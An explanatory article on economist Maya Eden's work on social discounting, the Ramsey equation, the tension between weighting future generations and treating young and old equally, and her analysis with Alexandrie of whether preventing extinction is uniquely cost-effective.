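# Maya Eden on social discounting and the welfare of future generations, 2020 to 2024

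## The social discount rate and Eden's papers

Maya Eden is an economist at the University of Zurich who studies how policymakers should weigh gains to some people against losses to others, including people not yet born. *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* (Eden, 2023) showed that, under standard assumptions, a policymaker who gives great weight to the future must also favour the young over the old. In another paper, she and Gustav Alexandrie found that standard models of population do not make preventing human extinction uniquely cost-effective. Both results bear on how much a government should spend now to benefit people later, a calculation that economists usually begin with the social discount rate.

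The social discount rate is the yearly rate at which a policymaker marks down consumption that people receive in the future, compared with consumption by people of the same age today. Consumption here means the goods and services that people use. A government needs some such rate because many public projects cost money at once and pay off slowly, sometimes after the people who paid have died. The standard method, which Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, set out for the British Treasury, converts every future cost and benefit into a present value:

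present value = (expected benefits in year t − expected costs in year t) / (1 + r)^t

Here r is the discount rate and t is the number of years from now. At a rate of 1.5%, the divisor for a loss 100 years from now is about 4.4, so a loss of $1 trillion counts as about $226 billion today. At 6%, the divisor is about 339, and the same loss counts as about $3 billion. A policymaker who could prevent the loss for $50 billion should do so at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

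The gap comes from compounding. Over ten years the two rates give present values that differ by a factor of about one and a half, a difference that other uncertainties in a project could easily outweigh. Over a hundred years they differ by a factor of more than 75. The choice of rate is therefore one consideration among several for a road, but for climate change, or anything else whose harm lies a century off, it can settle the answer before anyone looks at the policy's details.

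### Discounting consumption and discounting utility

A policymaker can discount future consumption without caring any less about future people. Suppose consumption per person grows by 2% a year. In 100 years people will consume about seven times as much as people do today, so an extra dollar will do less for them than for someone now. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to consumption, a dollar in 100 years does about as much good as 14 cents today. A policymaker who counts everyone's wellbeing equally would therefore discount consumption at about 2% a year.

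A policymaker who discounts utility counts the same wellbeing for less because it comes later. Utility is the economist's measure of how well a person's life goes, overall or in a given year. When the policymaker discounts the whole lives of people born later, Eden calls the rate the generational discount rate. Other economists often use the term "social rate of pure time preference". At a generational discount rate of 4%, the lifetime utility of someone born 100 years from now has about a fiftieth of the weight of an equally good life that starts today, compared with about nine-tenths at 0.1%.

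Many people would rather have a pleasure this year than the same pleasure in thirty years. The rate at which individuals discount their own future utility is their subjective discount rate. It does not logically have to equal the generational rate. A policymaker could accept that people are impatient about their own old age and still hold that a life beginning in 2126 matters as much as one beginning now. Much of the argument over discounting is about whether the two rates should be equal.

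### The Ramsey equation

An equation that goes back to Frank Ramsey, who published it in 1928, links these quantities. Eden gives it in this form:

r ≈ ρ + γg

In this version, r is the market interest rate, ρ (rho) is the subjective discount rate, g is the yearly growth rate of consumption, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person consumes more. When consumption rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about γ%. A high γ also means that people dislike consuming much more in one year than in another, so economists define it as the inverse of the "intertemporal elasticity of substitution", the readiness to shift consumption between dates.

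The equation can be derived by considering someone deciding whether to save one more dollar. A dollar saved now becomes 1 + r dollars next year. By then the saver will be consuming more, so each extra dollar will be less valuable by a factor of (1 + g)^γ. The saver also discounts next year's utility by a factor of 1 + ρ because it is a year away. Saving and spending are equally attractive when the return offsets both factors, that is, when 1 + r = (1 + ρ)(1 + g)^γ. For small rates, this is close to the sum above. With ρ at 4%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the exact product is 1.04 × 1.02 = 1.0608, and the sum is 4% + 1 × 2% = 6%.

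Economists can observe r and g fairly directly, but they have to infer ρ and γ from behaviour, and their estimates vary widely. The estimates Eden collected range from 0.5 or less to 10 or more for γ, and from zero or below to over 20% a year for ρ. The same interest rate is therefore compatible with very different accounts of how impatient people are. Eden pointed out that if γ were 10 and growth 2%, the growth term would be 20%, and any interest rate below that would imply that people are not impatient.

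A policymaker can use the same equation to choose a social discount rate. The generational discount rate then replaces ρ, and r becomes the rate at which the policymaker should discount consumption. When the equation describes a market, all its terms are facts about what people do, but here the first term is an ethical choice.

### Nordhaus and Stern

The best-known dispute over the rate is between the climate economists William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern. According to Eden, Nordhaus proposed a social discount rate of 6% in 2007, based on long-run estimates of the return to capital, and Stern proposed 1.5% in 2008, for reasons of fairness between generations. The difference between these rates has a large effect on the social cost of carbon, the money value of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

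The best argument for Nordhaus's figure is that the money could be invested instead. If capital really earns 6%, $100 billion invested today will grow to about $34 trillion in a century. A government that spends the $100 billion on preventing a loss of $1 trillion could have left future people many times as much by investing it. Discounting at the return to capital rejects projects that do less for the future than ordinary investment would. But this argument assumes that somebody will make the investment, leave it alone for a hundred years and give the proceeds to the people who suffer the loss. If the present generation spends the money on itself, future people will suffer the damage without compensation.

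The case also rests partly on a democratic argument. Market returns reflect the terms on which people trade the present against the future, and one may doubt whether an economist or a minister should overrule them. Eden's formal version of Nordhaus's position captures this by setting the generational discount rate equal to the rate at which individuals discount their own future utility.

Stern's best reason is that a date of birth is a poor ground for counting someone's life for less. Someone who spends freely at 30 and lives frugally at 70 has made a choice about their own life, which gives them no authority over a person born a century later. Stern set the generational rate at 0.1% rather than zero to allow for the small probability that humanity dies out. With γ at 1 and growth of 1.4% a year, the Ramsey equation gives a social discount rate of 1.5%, nearly all of which reflects the expectation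 that future people will be richer.

Insisting that each project be compared with the best alternative investment, as defenders of a 6% rate do, is compatible with equal concern for every generation. Defenders of 1.5% can accept that capital earns 6% but deny that this settles what a dollar is worth to someone not yet born. Their position is awkward to hold for climate policy alone. If society ought to discount future consumption at 1.5% while investments earn 6%, then people today are saving far too little, and the policymaker should want them to give up consumption for the future in every area of policy. Eden cites earlier work by other economists in which a gap between the social discount rate and the market rate has far-reaching consequences for optimal policy. Her own paper adds the consequences for people of different ages.

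The UK government now uses a headline discount rate of 3%, down from 3.5%. The rate is set out in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the manual for appraising public spending, which the Treasury revised on 28 October 2026 (University of York, 2026). The change followed a review by Freeman and Groom, who broke the old rate into 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for catastrophic risk. They noted that some economists think pure time preference should be zero and that there is little good evidence on what the public would choose, and they left it at 0.5%. Updating the other terms gave them a rate of 1.875% for benefits that carry no risk. They rounded this up to 2% after comparing it with, among other things, the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, and added 1% because the benefits of most projects rise and fall with the economy. Their method starts from a judgement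 about social welfare, as Stern's does, and then uses market returns as a check. They recommended a rate of 1.5% for projects that bring the most benefit in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics.

### Eden's career and papers

Eden came to these questions from macroeconomics. She received her doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2011 and then worked as an economist at the World Bank for six years, according to the UBS Center's *Prof. Maya Eden*. She moved to Brandeis University in 2017, became an associate professor there in 2022 and joined the University of Zurich as a professor in July 2024. Brandeis University's *Scholarship and Biography* also lists her as a senior research affiliate of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford centre where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources.

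Many of Eden's earlier papers, listed on the *Maya Eden* page of the bibliographic database RePEc, deal with inflation, finance and automation. She was already interested in who gains and who loses from policy when she was at the World Bank. In *Is there enough redistribution?* (2017), she calculated that most countries would benefit from slightly larger lump-sum payments to their citizens, funded by a uniform rise in taxes on labour income.

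Two papers from 2020 address the general problem of combining the interests of different people. *Welfare Analysis with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences* (Eden 2020, *Journal of Political Economy*) asks how much society should pay to reduce inequality. Economists usually treat an unequal distribution as a lottery over whose place one might occupy, and ask what a person would give up to avoid the gamble. But people differ in how much they mind risk, and it is unclear whose attitude should count. Eden's solution works in rounds. Each round builds a new lottery from the sure amounts that people would accept in place of the previous one. These amounts converge to a single equal amount for everyone that is as good for society as the original distribution.

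In *Aggregating Welfare Gains*, a Centre for Economic Policy Research (CEPR) discussion paper issued on 19 May 2020, Eden (2020) asked whether a policymaker can choose between two policies knowing only how each person's circumstances change and how large each person's "welfare gain" is, for instance as an equivalent percentage change in consumption. She proved that at most one rule works if the choice must also respect unanimous preferences and treat people with identical preferences alike. Under a common assumption about preferences, the rule is to write each person's percentage gain as a decimal, add 1, multiply the results together and approve the policy if the product exceeds 1. A policy worth 50% more consumption to one person and 40% less to another therefore fails, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

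Neither of the 2020 papers is about future generations, which Eden took up in later work. Eden and the economist Kevin Kuruc studied whether a larger population would make people richer or poorer in the long run. They released a first working paper, *Marginal Benefits of Population* (Eden and Kuruc, 2023), in January 2023. *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024), which they released through the Global Priorities Institute, appears to be a later version of it. Eden's paper with Alexandrie on extinction is also part of this later work.

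The discount-rate paper has the longest history. Eden (2021) first circulated it through the CEPR on 5 May 2021 and revised it on 21 July 2022, and *Econometrica* published it in November 2023. It also came out as a Global Priorities Institute working paper. In the abstract of that version, Eden (2021) took the opposite approach, starting with how much society should want to redistribute from today's old to today's young and deriving limits on the discount rate from the answer. By 2023 she was presenting the discount rate and redistribution between old and young as a single question.

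## Why a low discount rate favours the young over the old

Because the young were born later than the old, a policymaker who gives more weight to later generations also gives more weight to today's 20-year-olds relative to today's 80-year-olds. In her 2023 paper, Eden worked out the size of this effect, first in the model economists most often use for discounting and then for almost any social ranking that respects people's own choices.

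### The best division of consumption between ages

In the standard model, a person's lifetime utility is the sum of their utility in each year of life, discounted at the subjective rate, ρ. The policymaker adds up everyone's lifetime utility, discounted at the generational rate, ρˢ. Eden assumed that the policymaker can move consumption freely between people of different ages. The best ratio between the consumption of someone aged a′ and someone aged a is then

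c(a′) / c(a) = ((1 + ρˢ) / (1 + ρ))^((a′ − a)/γ)

where γ is the same as in the Ramsey equation.

When a′ is 80 and a is 20, the older person was born 60 years earlier, so a policymaker who discounts later generations gives that person's lifetime utility more weight, by a factor of (1 + ρˢ)^60. But people discount their own old age, so consumption at 80 adds less to lifetime utility than the same consumption at 20, by a factor of (1 + ρ)^60. If the two rates are equal, as in Eden's version of Nordhaus's position, the factors cancel and people of all ages should consume the same amount. If ρˢ is zero, only people's discounting of their own old age remains. With ρ at 4% and γ at 1, an 80-year-old should then consume (1/1.04)^60 ≈ 0.095 times as much as a 20-year-old. Stern's generational rate of 0.1% gives almost the same answer.

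Equal concern for all generations leads to favouring the young because people who discount their own future would rather consume more at 20 and less at 80. Anyone who spends a whole life under a policy that favours the young is therefore better off by their own preferences. People who are already old when the policy begins lose out, because they bear the cuts without having consumed more when they were young. A policymaker who counts every future generation equally accepts their loss for the sake of everyone who comes after.

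The ratio depends heavily on ρ and γ. With ρˢ at zero, the best consumption of an 80-year-old, as a share of a 20-year-old's, is as follows:

| Subjective discount rate (ρ) | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| 10% | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.56 |
| 20% | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.33 |

The conflict disappears if people do not discount their own future (ρ = 0). The gap between ages also stays moderate if people strongly dislike uneven consumption, as they do when γ is 10. But Eden noted that most direct estimates of ρ are well above zero, and that some studies of individual behaviour imply a gap of more than a hundred to one.

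A 2022 discussion-paper version used a more realistic model, in which Eden set the weight that people place on each age to match what Americans of that age spent in 2019. With a generational rate of 0.1%, the best policy was to build up more than three times as much capital. People in their 80s funded this by cutting their consumption by more than half at the start, while people in their 20s consumed 40% more. In the long run, people in their 20s consumed 120% more than they otherwise would have, and people in their 80s consumed 40% less. This tilt towards the young is milder than ten to one but still far from equal treatment.

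Patience also brings gains, which Eden illustrated with a climate model that Mikhail Golosov and colleagues published in 2014. The policymaker in this model decides how fast to burn oil and coal, whose emissions reduce later production. A policymaker with a generational rate of 0.1% burns them more slowly than one with a rate of 4%. After 2,000 years, average consumption is 56 times as high under the patient policy, and even 80-year-olds consume 13 times as much. But old people do worse under the patient policy for about 800 years, after which every age group is better off.

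Eden's consequentialist framework requires the social objective to stay the same whatever options are available. It therefore rules out combining a 0.1% discount rate for climate policy with a 4% rate for dividing a fixed sum between people alive today.

### The general result

The standard model does not account for changes in people's needs as they age, or for a policymaker who cares about inequality between lives as well as total utility. Eden therefore looked for a result that would hold without any particular formula for utility or social welfare.

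Her simplest example has two generations, A and B, each of which lives for two periods. When A is old, B is young. In the next period A has died and B is old. Everyone consumes the same amount in every period, and the policymaker considers small additions to it. Two quantities describe the policymaker's views:

- M is the amount that does as much good in the hands of a young person as one dollar does in the hands of an old person at the same date. If M is below 1, the policymaker favours the young.
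- R is the amount that a person must receive when old to make up for losing one dollar when young. If the policymaker is nonpaternalistic, the person's own preferences determine R.

A dollar for A in old age is as good as M dollars for B in youth, and M dollars for B in youth are as good as R × M dollars for B in old age. A dollar for today's old is therefore as good as R × M dollars for the old of the next period. The social discount rate, rˢ, compares exactly these two groups, so

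1 + rˢ = R × M

Suppose B's members would need $1.50 when old to make up for losing a dollar when young, so that R is 1.5. A policymaker who ignores birthdates sets rˢ at zero, so M must be 1/1.5, or about 0.67, which means that giving 67 cents to a young person does as much good as giving a dollar to an old one. If the policymaker instead ignores age, M is 1 and rˢ must be 50% per period.

For a policymaker to ignore both age and birthdate, R must be 1. That policymaker would take a dollar from B's members when they are young to give them $1.01 when they are old. They would refuse this exchange if they could, and nobody else gains from it. Therefore, if people discount their own future, a nonpaternalistic policymaker cannot ignore both age and birthdate.

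Market interest rates give a lower limit for R. People who are free to save will do so until a dollar today is worth exactly 1 + r dollars next year to them, where r is the market rate. People who would like to borrow but cannot will value a dollar today even more highly. For a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old, this gives

M ≤ ((1 + rˢ) / (1 + r))^60

Eden applied this to Nordhaus's market rate of 6% and Stern's social rate of 1.5%. At 6%, a dollar grows to about $33 in 60 years, so a 20-year-old saver values a dollar now as much as $33 at age 80. At 1.5%, the policymaker values a dollar for today's 80-year-olds as much as only $2.44 for people who will be 80 in 60 years. Dividing 2.44 by 33 gives 0.074, so $7.40 for a 20-year-old does at least as much good as $100 for an 80-year-old. Eden reported the limit as 0.06, or $6, which matches an approximation she used in the same paper, (1 − 0.045)^60.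 The difference is too small to affect her argument.

Over longer periods, the policymaker has more freedom to choose when to favour the young, but cannot put it off for ever. With a social discount rate of 1.5% over 120 years, a policymaker could treat today's 20-year-olds and 80-year-olds alike, but 60 years from now about 55 cents for a 20-year-old would have to count for as much as $100 for an 80-year-old. Eden's rounded figures give 36 cents.

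### How well the premises hold

The 6% market rate is the most doubtful premise. Eden's inequality uses the interest rate on bonds, whereas 6% is a return on capital that includes a reward for bearing risk. She acknowledged in the 2022 version that 6% is higher than the risk-free rate. The limit on M is about 0.23 at a market rate of 4%, about 0.41 at 3%, and about 0.74 at 2%, which is close to the risk-free rate that Freeman and Groom used for Britain. Many people could accept preferring $74 for a 20-year-old to $100 for an 80-year-old. However, some young adults pay far more than 2% to borrow or cannot borrow at all, so R is higher for them and the limit on M is lower.

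The blogger Decker argued in *Should We Take Everything from the Old to Give to the Young?* that observed impatience partly reflects such credit limits and is weak evidence of how much people care about their future. If so, the true ρ is lower than many estimates, and the best division of consumption is less unequal. But the general result does not depend on the true ρ, because a young person who is short of money gets more from an extra dollar whatever the reason for the shortage.

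Eden also assumed that everyone lives to the same age, but people may discount consumption at 80 because they might not live to enjoy it. Fenichel, Kotchen and Addicott (2017), in *Even the Representative Agent Must Die*, derived utility discount rates from mortality and found them to be within the range macroeconomists and climate economists already use. If mortality explains most of ρ, most of the tenfold gap in consumption disappears. The risk of death makes a promise of consumption at 80 less valuable to a 20-year-old, but keeping the promise also takes fewer resources, because fewer people live to claim it.

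Mortality has less effect on the general result. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people aged 20 live to 80, and that savings are worth nothing to those who die. All 100 will be content to give up a dollar each if each survivor receives $33. This comes to about $20 for each dollar given up, so the limit on M rises from 0.074 to about 0.12.

Another premise is that the government can freely transfer money between people of different ages. Caplin and Leahy (2023), in *Missing Participants, Missing Markets, and the Social Discount Rate*, drew on Eden's working paper to show what this premise implies. Consider a project that costs today's 20-year-olds a dollar and pays $2.44 to people who will be 20 in 60 years. The government could instead cancel the project, wait 60 years, take $33 from today's 20-year-olds when they are 80 and give it to the young. Today's 20-year-olds would regard the two plans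 as equally costly, but the second gives the future young over 13 times as much. A government that cares about future generations and can make such transfers should therefore prefer them to projects that earn less than the market rate.

Real governments have made pension promises, and their taxes discourage work and saving. Eden set these limits aside to find out what the policymaker would choose without them. When they restrict what a government can do, a project with a low return may be the best remaining way to help later generations. The policymaker's views about age stay the same, but the government cannot fully act on them.

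Caplin and Leahy further challenge nonpaternalism. In their model, people discount the past as well as the future, so an 80-year-old cares less about what they consumed at 20 than they did at the time, and may wish they had saved more. Market interest rates reflect only people's preferences at the age when they save. A government that also gives weight to their later preferences will want them to save more and will use a social discount rate below the market rate. It cannot replace this saving with a transfer between ages, because a person's younger and older selves never live at the same date. In Eden's terms, R falls, which allows a low social discount rate without a strong preference for the young. The argument is good if a person's later regrets should count against their earlier choices. Caplin and Leahy acknowledged that the extra saving makes people worse off at the time.

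In *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, Eden (2024) found that people's concern for their own descendants has almost no effect on the social ranking when the policymaker gives enough weight to future generations. She also found that it has no effect at all if population growth is constant.

### Replies and rival accounts

In 2015, Marc Fleurbaey and Stéphane Zuber had instead concluded that market interest rates are largely irrelevant over long periods. As Eden describes their argument, they split a transfer between people living at different times into a transfer between the two people at their births and transfers within each person's life. A life lasts less than a century, so over several centuries the result depends mostly on the comparison between births.

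Eden split the transfer between people born at different times into smaller steps. To move a dollar from a 40-year-old in 2020 to a 40-year-old in 2080, the policymaker can give it to a 20-year-old in 2020, let that person save it until 2040, pass it to someone who is 20 in 2040, and so on. Each step moves money either within one life, where the market rate applies, or between people of different ages at the same date. Eden's way of splitting the transfer and Fleurbaey and Zuber's are both arithmetically valid. Fleurbaey and Zuber's allows a policymaker to choose a long-run rate on ethical grounds without consulting the market, but Eden's shows that this choice, together with the market rate, limits how the policymaker can treat people of different ages.

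*When Does Social Discounting Favor the Young?* (Buhai, 2026) is the most direct reply to Eden since publication. Eden assumed that all members of a generation consume the same amount, but people of the same age differ in wealth, earnings and health. In one of Buhai's examples, an extra dollar has a social value of 6 if it goes to an old person, 8 if it goes to a young person who gains a lot from extra money, and 4 if it goes to a young person who gains less. The same policymaker would therefore favour the old person over the second young person but not over the first.

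Buhai also compared people aged 25 to 34 with people aged 45 to 54 in a model economy, after adjusting for how much each person gains from an extra dollar. Every comparison between closely matched individuals favoured the younger person, but the ranking of the two groups depended on how Buhai combined these comparisons. Some types of people could not be linked by any chain of matches, so the model did not determine their weights relative to the rest. One way of scaling the weights favoured the older group, while a comparison restricted to the largest linked set favoured the younger.

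Eden's result still holds when a young person and an old person are alike in the other ways that matter, and Buhai calls it the right starting point. But it does not justify always favouring one age group, because a policymaker with a low discount rate could put a poor pensioner ahead of a rich graduate.

### Four ways out

Eden's interpretation of the result changed between versions. In the 2021 working paper, she used it to argue for a social discount rate close to the market rate. She estimated from a survey of 21,570 American households that consumption hardly varies with age after adjusting for household size. If the old and the young also get similar enjoyment from an extra dollar, there is little to gain by moving money between them. M is then close to 1, and the social rate should lie between 0.2 percentage points below the market rate and 0.6 points above it.

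The calculation depends on the claim about enjoyment, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. Eden found that people of different ages report similar interest and pleasure in doing things, and that the old spend more on medical care, which suggests that they need the money at least as much as the young do. But sight and hearing decline with age, which may reduce how much people get from some kinds of spending.

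Other economists distrust market rates as a guide to discounting. In *Discounting the Distant Future* (2023), Heal, Kaufman and Millner criticised the US Environmental Protection Agency for inferring its discount rate from market returns without engaging with the ethical debate. In *Choosing the Future*, Millner and Heal found the market approach not fully persuasive even if markets are perfect. Eden's 2021 argument is less open to this criticism because it starts from an ethical judgement about people alive today.

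The published paper no longer recommends a rate. It describes a conflict among equal concern for all generations, equal concern for all ages and respect for people's own choices, and offers four responses to it.

A policymaker can accept the preference for the young. In 2021 Eden wrote that this would mean large cuts to social security and Medicare, the US public programmes for pensions and older people's health care, to pay for schools, child care and playgrounds. The two programmes make up 35% of the US budget, according to Decker. Tyler Cowen (2023), on the blog *Marginal Revolution*, welcomed lower discount rates but doubted that governments would apply them consistently by spending less on the elderly. A government that uses a low rate only for climate policy avoids these cuts by ignoring part of what the rate implies.

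A policymaker who discounts the lives of future generations can treat the young and old equally, but must then neglect even disastrous harms if they are far enough in the future. The 2022 version suggested a milder variant, in which the policymaker gives priority to people whose lives go worse. If future people will be richer, this supports a high discount rate without giving their lives less weight because they begin later. But it depends on continued growth, which climate damage could slow.

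The policymaker can instead be paternalistic and hold that people save too little for their own good. Subsidies for retirement saving already partly reflect this view. But to remove the conflict entirely, the policymaker would have to disregard people's discounting of their own future, and Eden expected many people to object to so much interference in their saving.

The last response is to give up the consequentialist framework. A government could then treat all ages equally when it sets pensions, give great weight to the future when it sets climate policy, and defer to individuals about their own saving. This fits how many people think about the three questions. But one policy, such as cutting pensions to pay for flood defences, can raise several of them at once. Without a single objective, the government needs another rule to decide which concern comes first, and Eden's paper does not provide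 one.

### Eden's research since 2023

Eden now has funding to look for such alternatives. The Swiss National Science Foundation has granted her 782,282 Swiss francs for a four-year project, "Non-Consequentialist Approaches to Normative Economics", which covers individual rights, fair procedures, transparency and obligations to future generations (UBS Center, 2026). In UBS Center's *Exploring the ethics of population and individual rights* (2025), Eden distinguished the best option from the one someone should choose. For instance, a person from a very religious family may have the right to lead a secular life even if the family's distress makes the outcome worse overall.

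Simpson's University of Zurich profile of Eden, *Can Fair Decisions Be Calculated?*, describes how she states ethical principles mathematically and checks which policies satisfy all of them. If none does, policymakers at least have to decide which principle to relax.

A larger grant, of €1,993,568, from the European Research Council funds Eden's five-year project, "Non-Utilitarian Perspectives on Population Policy", according to UBS Center's *ERC Grants for research on land markets and population policy* (2026). She will study how governments should respond to falling birth rates. *Population policies for future generations*, the project summary in the European Union's research database, CORDIS, lists three considerations she plans to build into a macroeconomic model. People may have a right to make their own decisions about having children. Scientific and cultural achievements may have value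 in themselves, and raising more children could take resources away from them. Policymakers may also have special obligations to people alive today, in which case they could reasonably turn down a larger and richer future population if it would require too much sacrifice from those people.

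## Whether population recovers after a catastrophe short of extinction

Equal concern for every generation also affects how much humanity's survival matters. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. For people alive at the time, the largest difference is between the first and second outcomes. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was much greater, because Earth could remain habitable for another billion years and extinction would prevent all the lives people could lead in that time.

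His ranking depends on what happens to the survivors' descendants. If they rebuild the old population within a few thousand years, the war that kills 99% prevents only a tiny share of all future lives. If population stays at 1% of what it would have been, that war prevents 99% of future lives, and extinction would prevent only the last 1%. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) examined which of these outcomes follows from the models economists use to explain births. Their paper became a chapter of the book *Essays on Longtermism* in 2025.

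### The case for putting extinction first

Alexandrie and Eden reconstructed the argument for giving priority to extinction risk mitigation, which means spending that lowers the probability that humanity dies out. It has two premises:

1. The social value of an intervention that affects population is roughly proportional to how much it raises the expected population in the long run.
2. Extra philanthropic money raises the expected long-run population more when it goes to extinction risk mitigation than when it goes to any other such intervention.

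The first premise follows if a good life adds the same value whenever someone lives it, and if nearly all the lives we can expect are far in the future and good. Both claims have critics. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued against expecting such a vast future, and Pettigrew (2022) pointed out in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* that work to secure a long, happy future also makes a long, miserable one more likely. Alexandrie and Eden granted both claims and disputed the second premise.

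That premise depends on the recovery assumption, that population returns to its former path after any catastrophe short of extinction. It also requires saving lives to be a cheaper way to raise long-run population than any alternative, such as changing social norms about family size or permanently increasing the supply of natural resources.

### The long-term value ratio

A philanthropist comparing two ways of spending money would normally have to estimate how much an extra dollar reduces each risk, which is very hard to do for extinction. Alexandrie and Eden avoided this by assuming that governments have already divided their budget sensibly between risks, as judged by the effect on the lives of people alive now.

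In their framework, policymakers spend mᵢ on preventing event i. Its probability is Cᵢ(mᵢ), which falls as spending rises, but by less with each extra dollar. Uᵢ is the number of present lives if event i happens and U₀ the number if no catastrophe happens. Policymakers who care only about present lives move money between risks until an extra dollar does equally well everywhere:

Cᵢ′(mᵢ) × (Uᵢ − U₀) = v

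Here Cᵢ′ is the change in probability from an extra dollar, and v is the same for every risk. A philanthropist who counts all generations equally cares instead about W, the number of present and future lives together. To this philanthropist, an extra dollar is worth Cᵢ′(mᵢ) × (Wᵢ − W₀). Replacing Cᵢ′(mᵢ) with v / (Uᵢ − U₀) gives

value of an extra dollar = v × (Wᵢ − W₀) / (Uᵢ − U₀)

Since v is the same for every risk, comparing risks only requires comparing the fraction, which Alexandrie and Eden call the long-term value ratio. They scale U and W so that each is 1 without a catastrophe and 0 after extinction. The ratio is then the percentage of all present and future lives that would be lost in an event, divided by the percentage of present lives that would be lost.

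Suppose a million dollars lowers the probability of extinction by one in a billion. With 8 billion people alive, it saves eight present lives on average. If policymakers have balanced their spending, a million dollars spent on preventing a war that would kill half of humanity must also save eight present lives on average, so it must lower the probability of that war by two in a billion. The two uses of the money are equally good in the long run if the war would also cost half of all future lives, but preventing the war does very little for the long run if population would soon recover.

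Extinction always has a ratio of 1, because it eliminates all present lives and all future ones. Under the recovery assumption, any smaller catastrophe eliminates a smaller share of present and future lives combined than of present lives alone, so its ratio is below 1. The longer humanity lasts after recovering, the closer the ratio gets to zero.

The ratio can exceed 1 only if the loss grows over time, and it has an upper limit because humanity cannot lose more than 100% of its future. That limit is about 1.01 for an event that kills 99% of people and about 2.9 for one that kills 35%. In a summary of the chapter, Alexandrie accidentally swapped the two cases, putting the ratio above 1 when population recovers and below 1 when the loss grows. Alexandrie still correctly concluded that extinction takes priority only if population at least partly recovers.

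### Three models of births

Suppose half of all people die and everything else survives. Each remaining farmer has twice as much land and each factory worker has twice as many machines, so wages and wealth per person rise. Living standards for ordinary Europeans rose after the Black Death, although historians disagree about how much and why. Whether population then recovers depends on how births respond to higher wages and wealth.

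A catastrophe may not change how many children the survivors have. If social norms determine the family size they aim for, a catastrophe that kills half the population leaves it 50% lower until the norms change. Until then, the percentage loss equals the initial loss, a ratio of 1, for a catastrophe of any size.

In the Malthusian model, a fixed supply of natural resources limits population. After a catastrophe, each survivor has more land and income, so people can afford more children, and population grows back to its old limit. This is the only one of the three models that clearly supports the recovery assumption. But few economists think it explains births today, because industrial technology has loosened resource limits and birth rates have fallen as incomes have risen. The model also weakens the claim that saving lives is the cheapest way to raise long-run population. If farmland sets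 the limit, preventing the permanent loss of 1% of it keeps long-run population 1% higher, which also gives a ratio of 1.

The third model, which Gary Becker and Robert Barro published in 1988 and 1989, is the one economists most often use to study how economic conditions affect modern births. A parent's utility is

uₜ = cₜ^σ + α × nₜ^(1−ε) × uₜ₊₁

where c is the parent's consumption, n is the number of children, uₜ₊₁ is the utility of each child, and α measures how much parents value having children. The exponents are between 0 and 1, so each extra unit of consumption and each extra child adds less than the one before. Raising a child takes goods and working time. People can build more of every kind of capital, so no fixed resource limits population.

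Higher wages let the survivors afford more children, but they also increase the earnings lost in raising each child. With the one-third capital share that Alexandrie and Eden used, doubling the capital per worker raises wages by about 26% if people work the same hours, so the time needed to raise a child also costs about 26% more. Whichever effect is stronger, it lasts only until capital per worker returns to normal. Births then return to replacement level, and population has no tendency to return to its former size.

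Alexandrie and Eden calibrated this model with 25-year generations, no technological progress and a child taking up 16% of a parent's working time. When the catastrophe killed less than about 13% of people, population partly recovered. Above 13%, the cost of time dominated and the loss grew. The ratio was highest for a loss of about 35%. They cautioned readers to conclude only that preventing some smaller catastrophes could have a ratio above 1. The exercise can't support a stronger conclusion, because the 13% and 35% figures come from a single set of parameter values and no modern disaster has killed enough of the world's people to test them.

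### When capital is lost along with people

Another result holds whichever effect is stronger. In these models, parents decide how many children to have based on their own wages and wealth, not on the size of the population. Suppose a nuclear war kills half the people and destroys half the capital (machines, buildings and other productive assets). The amount of capital per worker, or capital-labour ratio, stays the same. If halving both labour and capital also halves output, which economists call constant returns to scale, wages stay the same too. Survivors then have as many children as they would have had without the war, so population remains 50% lower permanently and the ratio is 1, the same as for extinction.

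Alexandrie's summary adds a condition. The result holds in all three models only if the war also destroys natural resources in the same proportion. If the land survives, a Malthusian population will grow back. For a catastrophe that kills half of humanity, the ratios are therefore as follows:

| Model | Only people lost | Half of capital also lost | Half of capital and natural resources also lost |
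|---|---|---|---|
| Social norms | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Malthusian | below 1 | below 1 | 1 |
| Barro-Becker | above 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pandemic is closest to the first column because it leaves buildings and machines intact, while wars and asteroids also destroy capital. Alexandrie and Eden also proposed combining malaria nets with investment to increase population and capital at the same time, to show that philanthropists could act on the result.

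Constant returns to scale are least plausible after the largest catastrophes. An economy with a hundredth of today's population might not be able to sustain industries that need many specialists and large markets. The survivors would then be poorer than these models imply, even with the same capital per worker.

### Fewer people, fewer ideas

Alexandrie and Eden acknowledged that they had ignored the effect of population on technological progress. Eden and Kuruc modelled this effect and weighed it against the benefit of sharing natural resources among fewer people. Output in their model depends on labour, capital, natural resources and a stock of knowledge, A, which everyone can use at once. With a population of N,

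growth rate of A = s × N^λ × A^(−β) − δ

Here s is the productivity of research, and λ measures how much extra people add to it. A higher β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly as knowledge grows, and δ is the rate at which people forget old ideas or stop using them. If population is constant, knowledge stops growing once new ideas only just replace the lost ones:

A = (s × N^λ / δ)^(1/β)

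A population 1% larger therefore has about λ/β per cent more knowledge in the long run. It also has 1% less of the fixed natural resources per person, which lowers income per person by 1% times the share of income that goes to the owners of those resources. Eden and Kuruc took λ/β to be about 0.3, based on earlier studies, and the resource share to be about 0.03. That share has not trended upward for half a century, although world population doubled. In a 2023 version that also allowed for changes in capital, Eden and Kuruc estimated that a 1% larger population raises long-run income per person by 0.17% to 0.8%.

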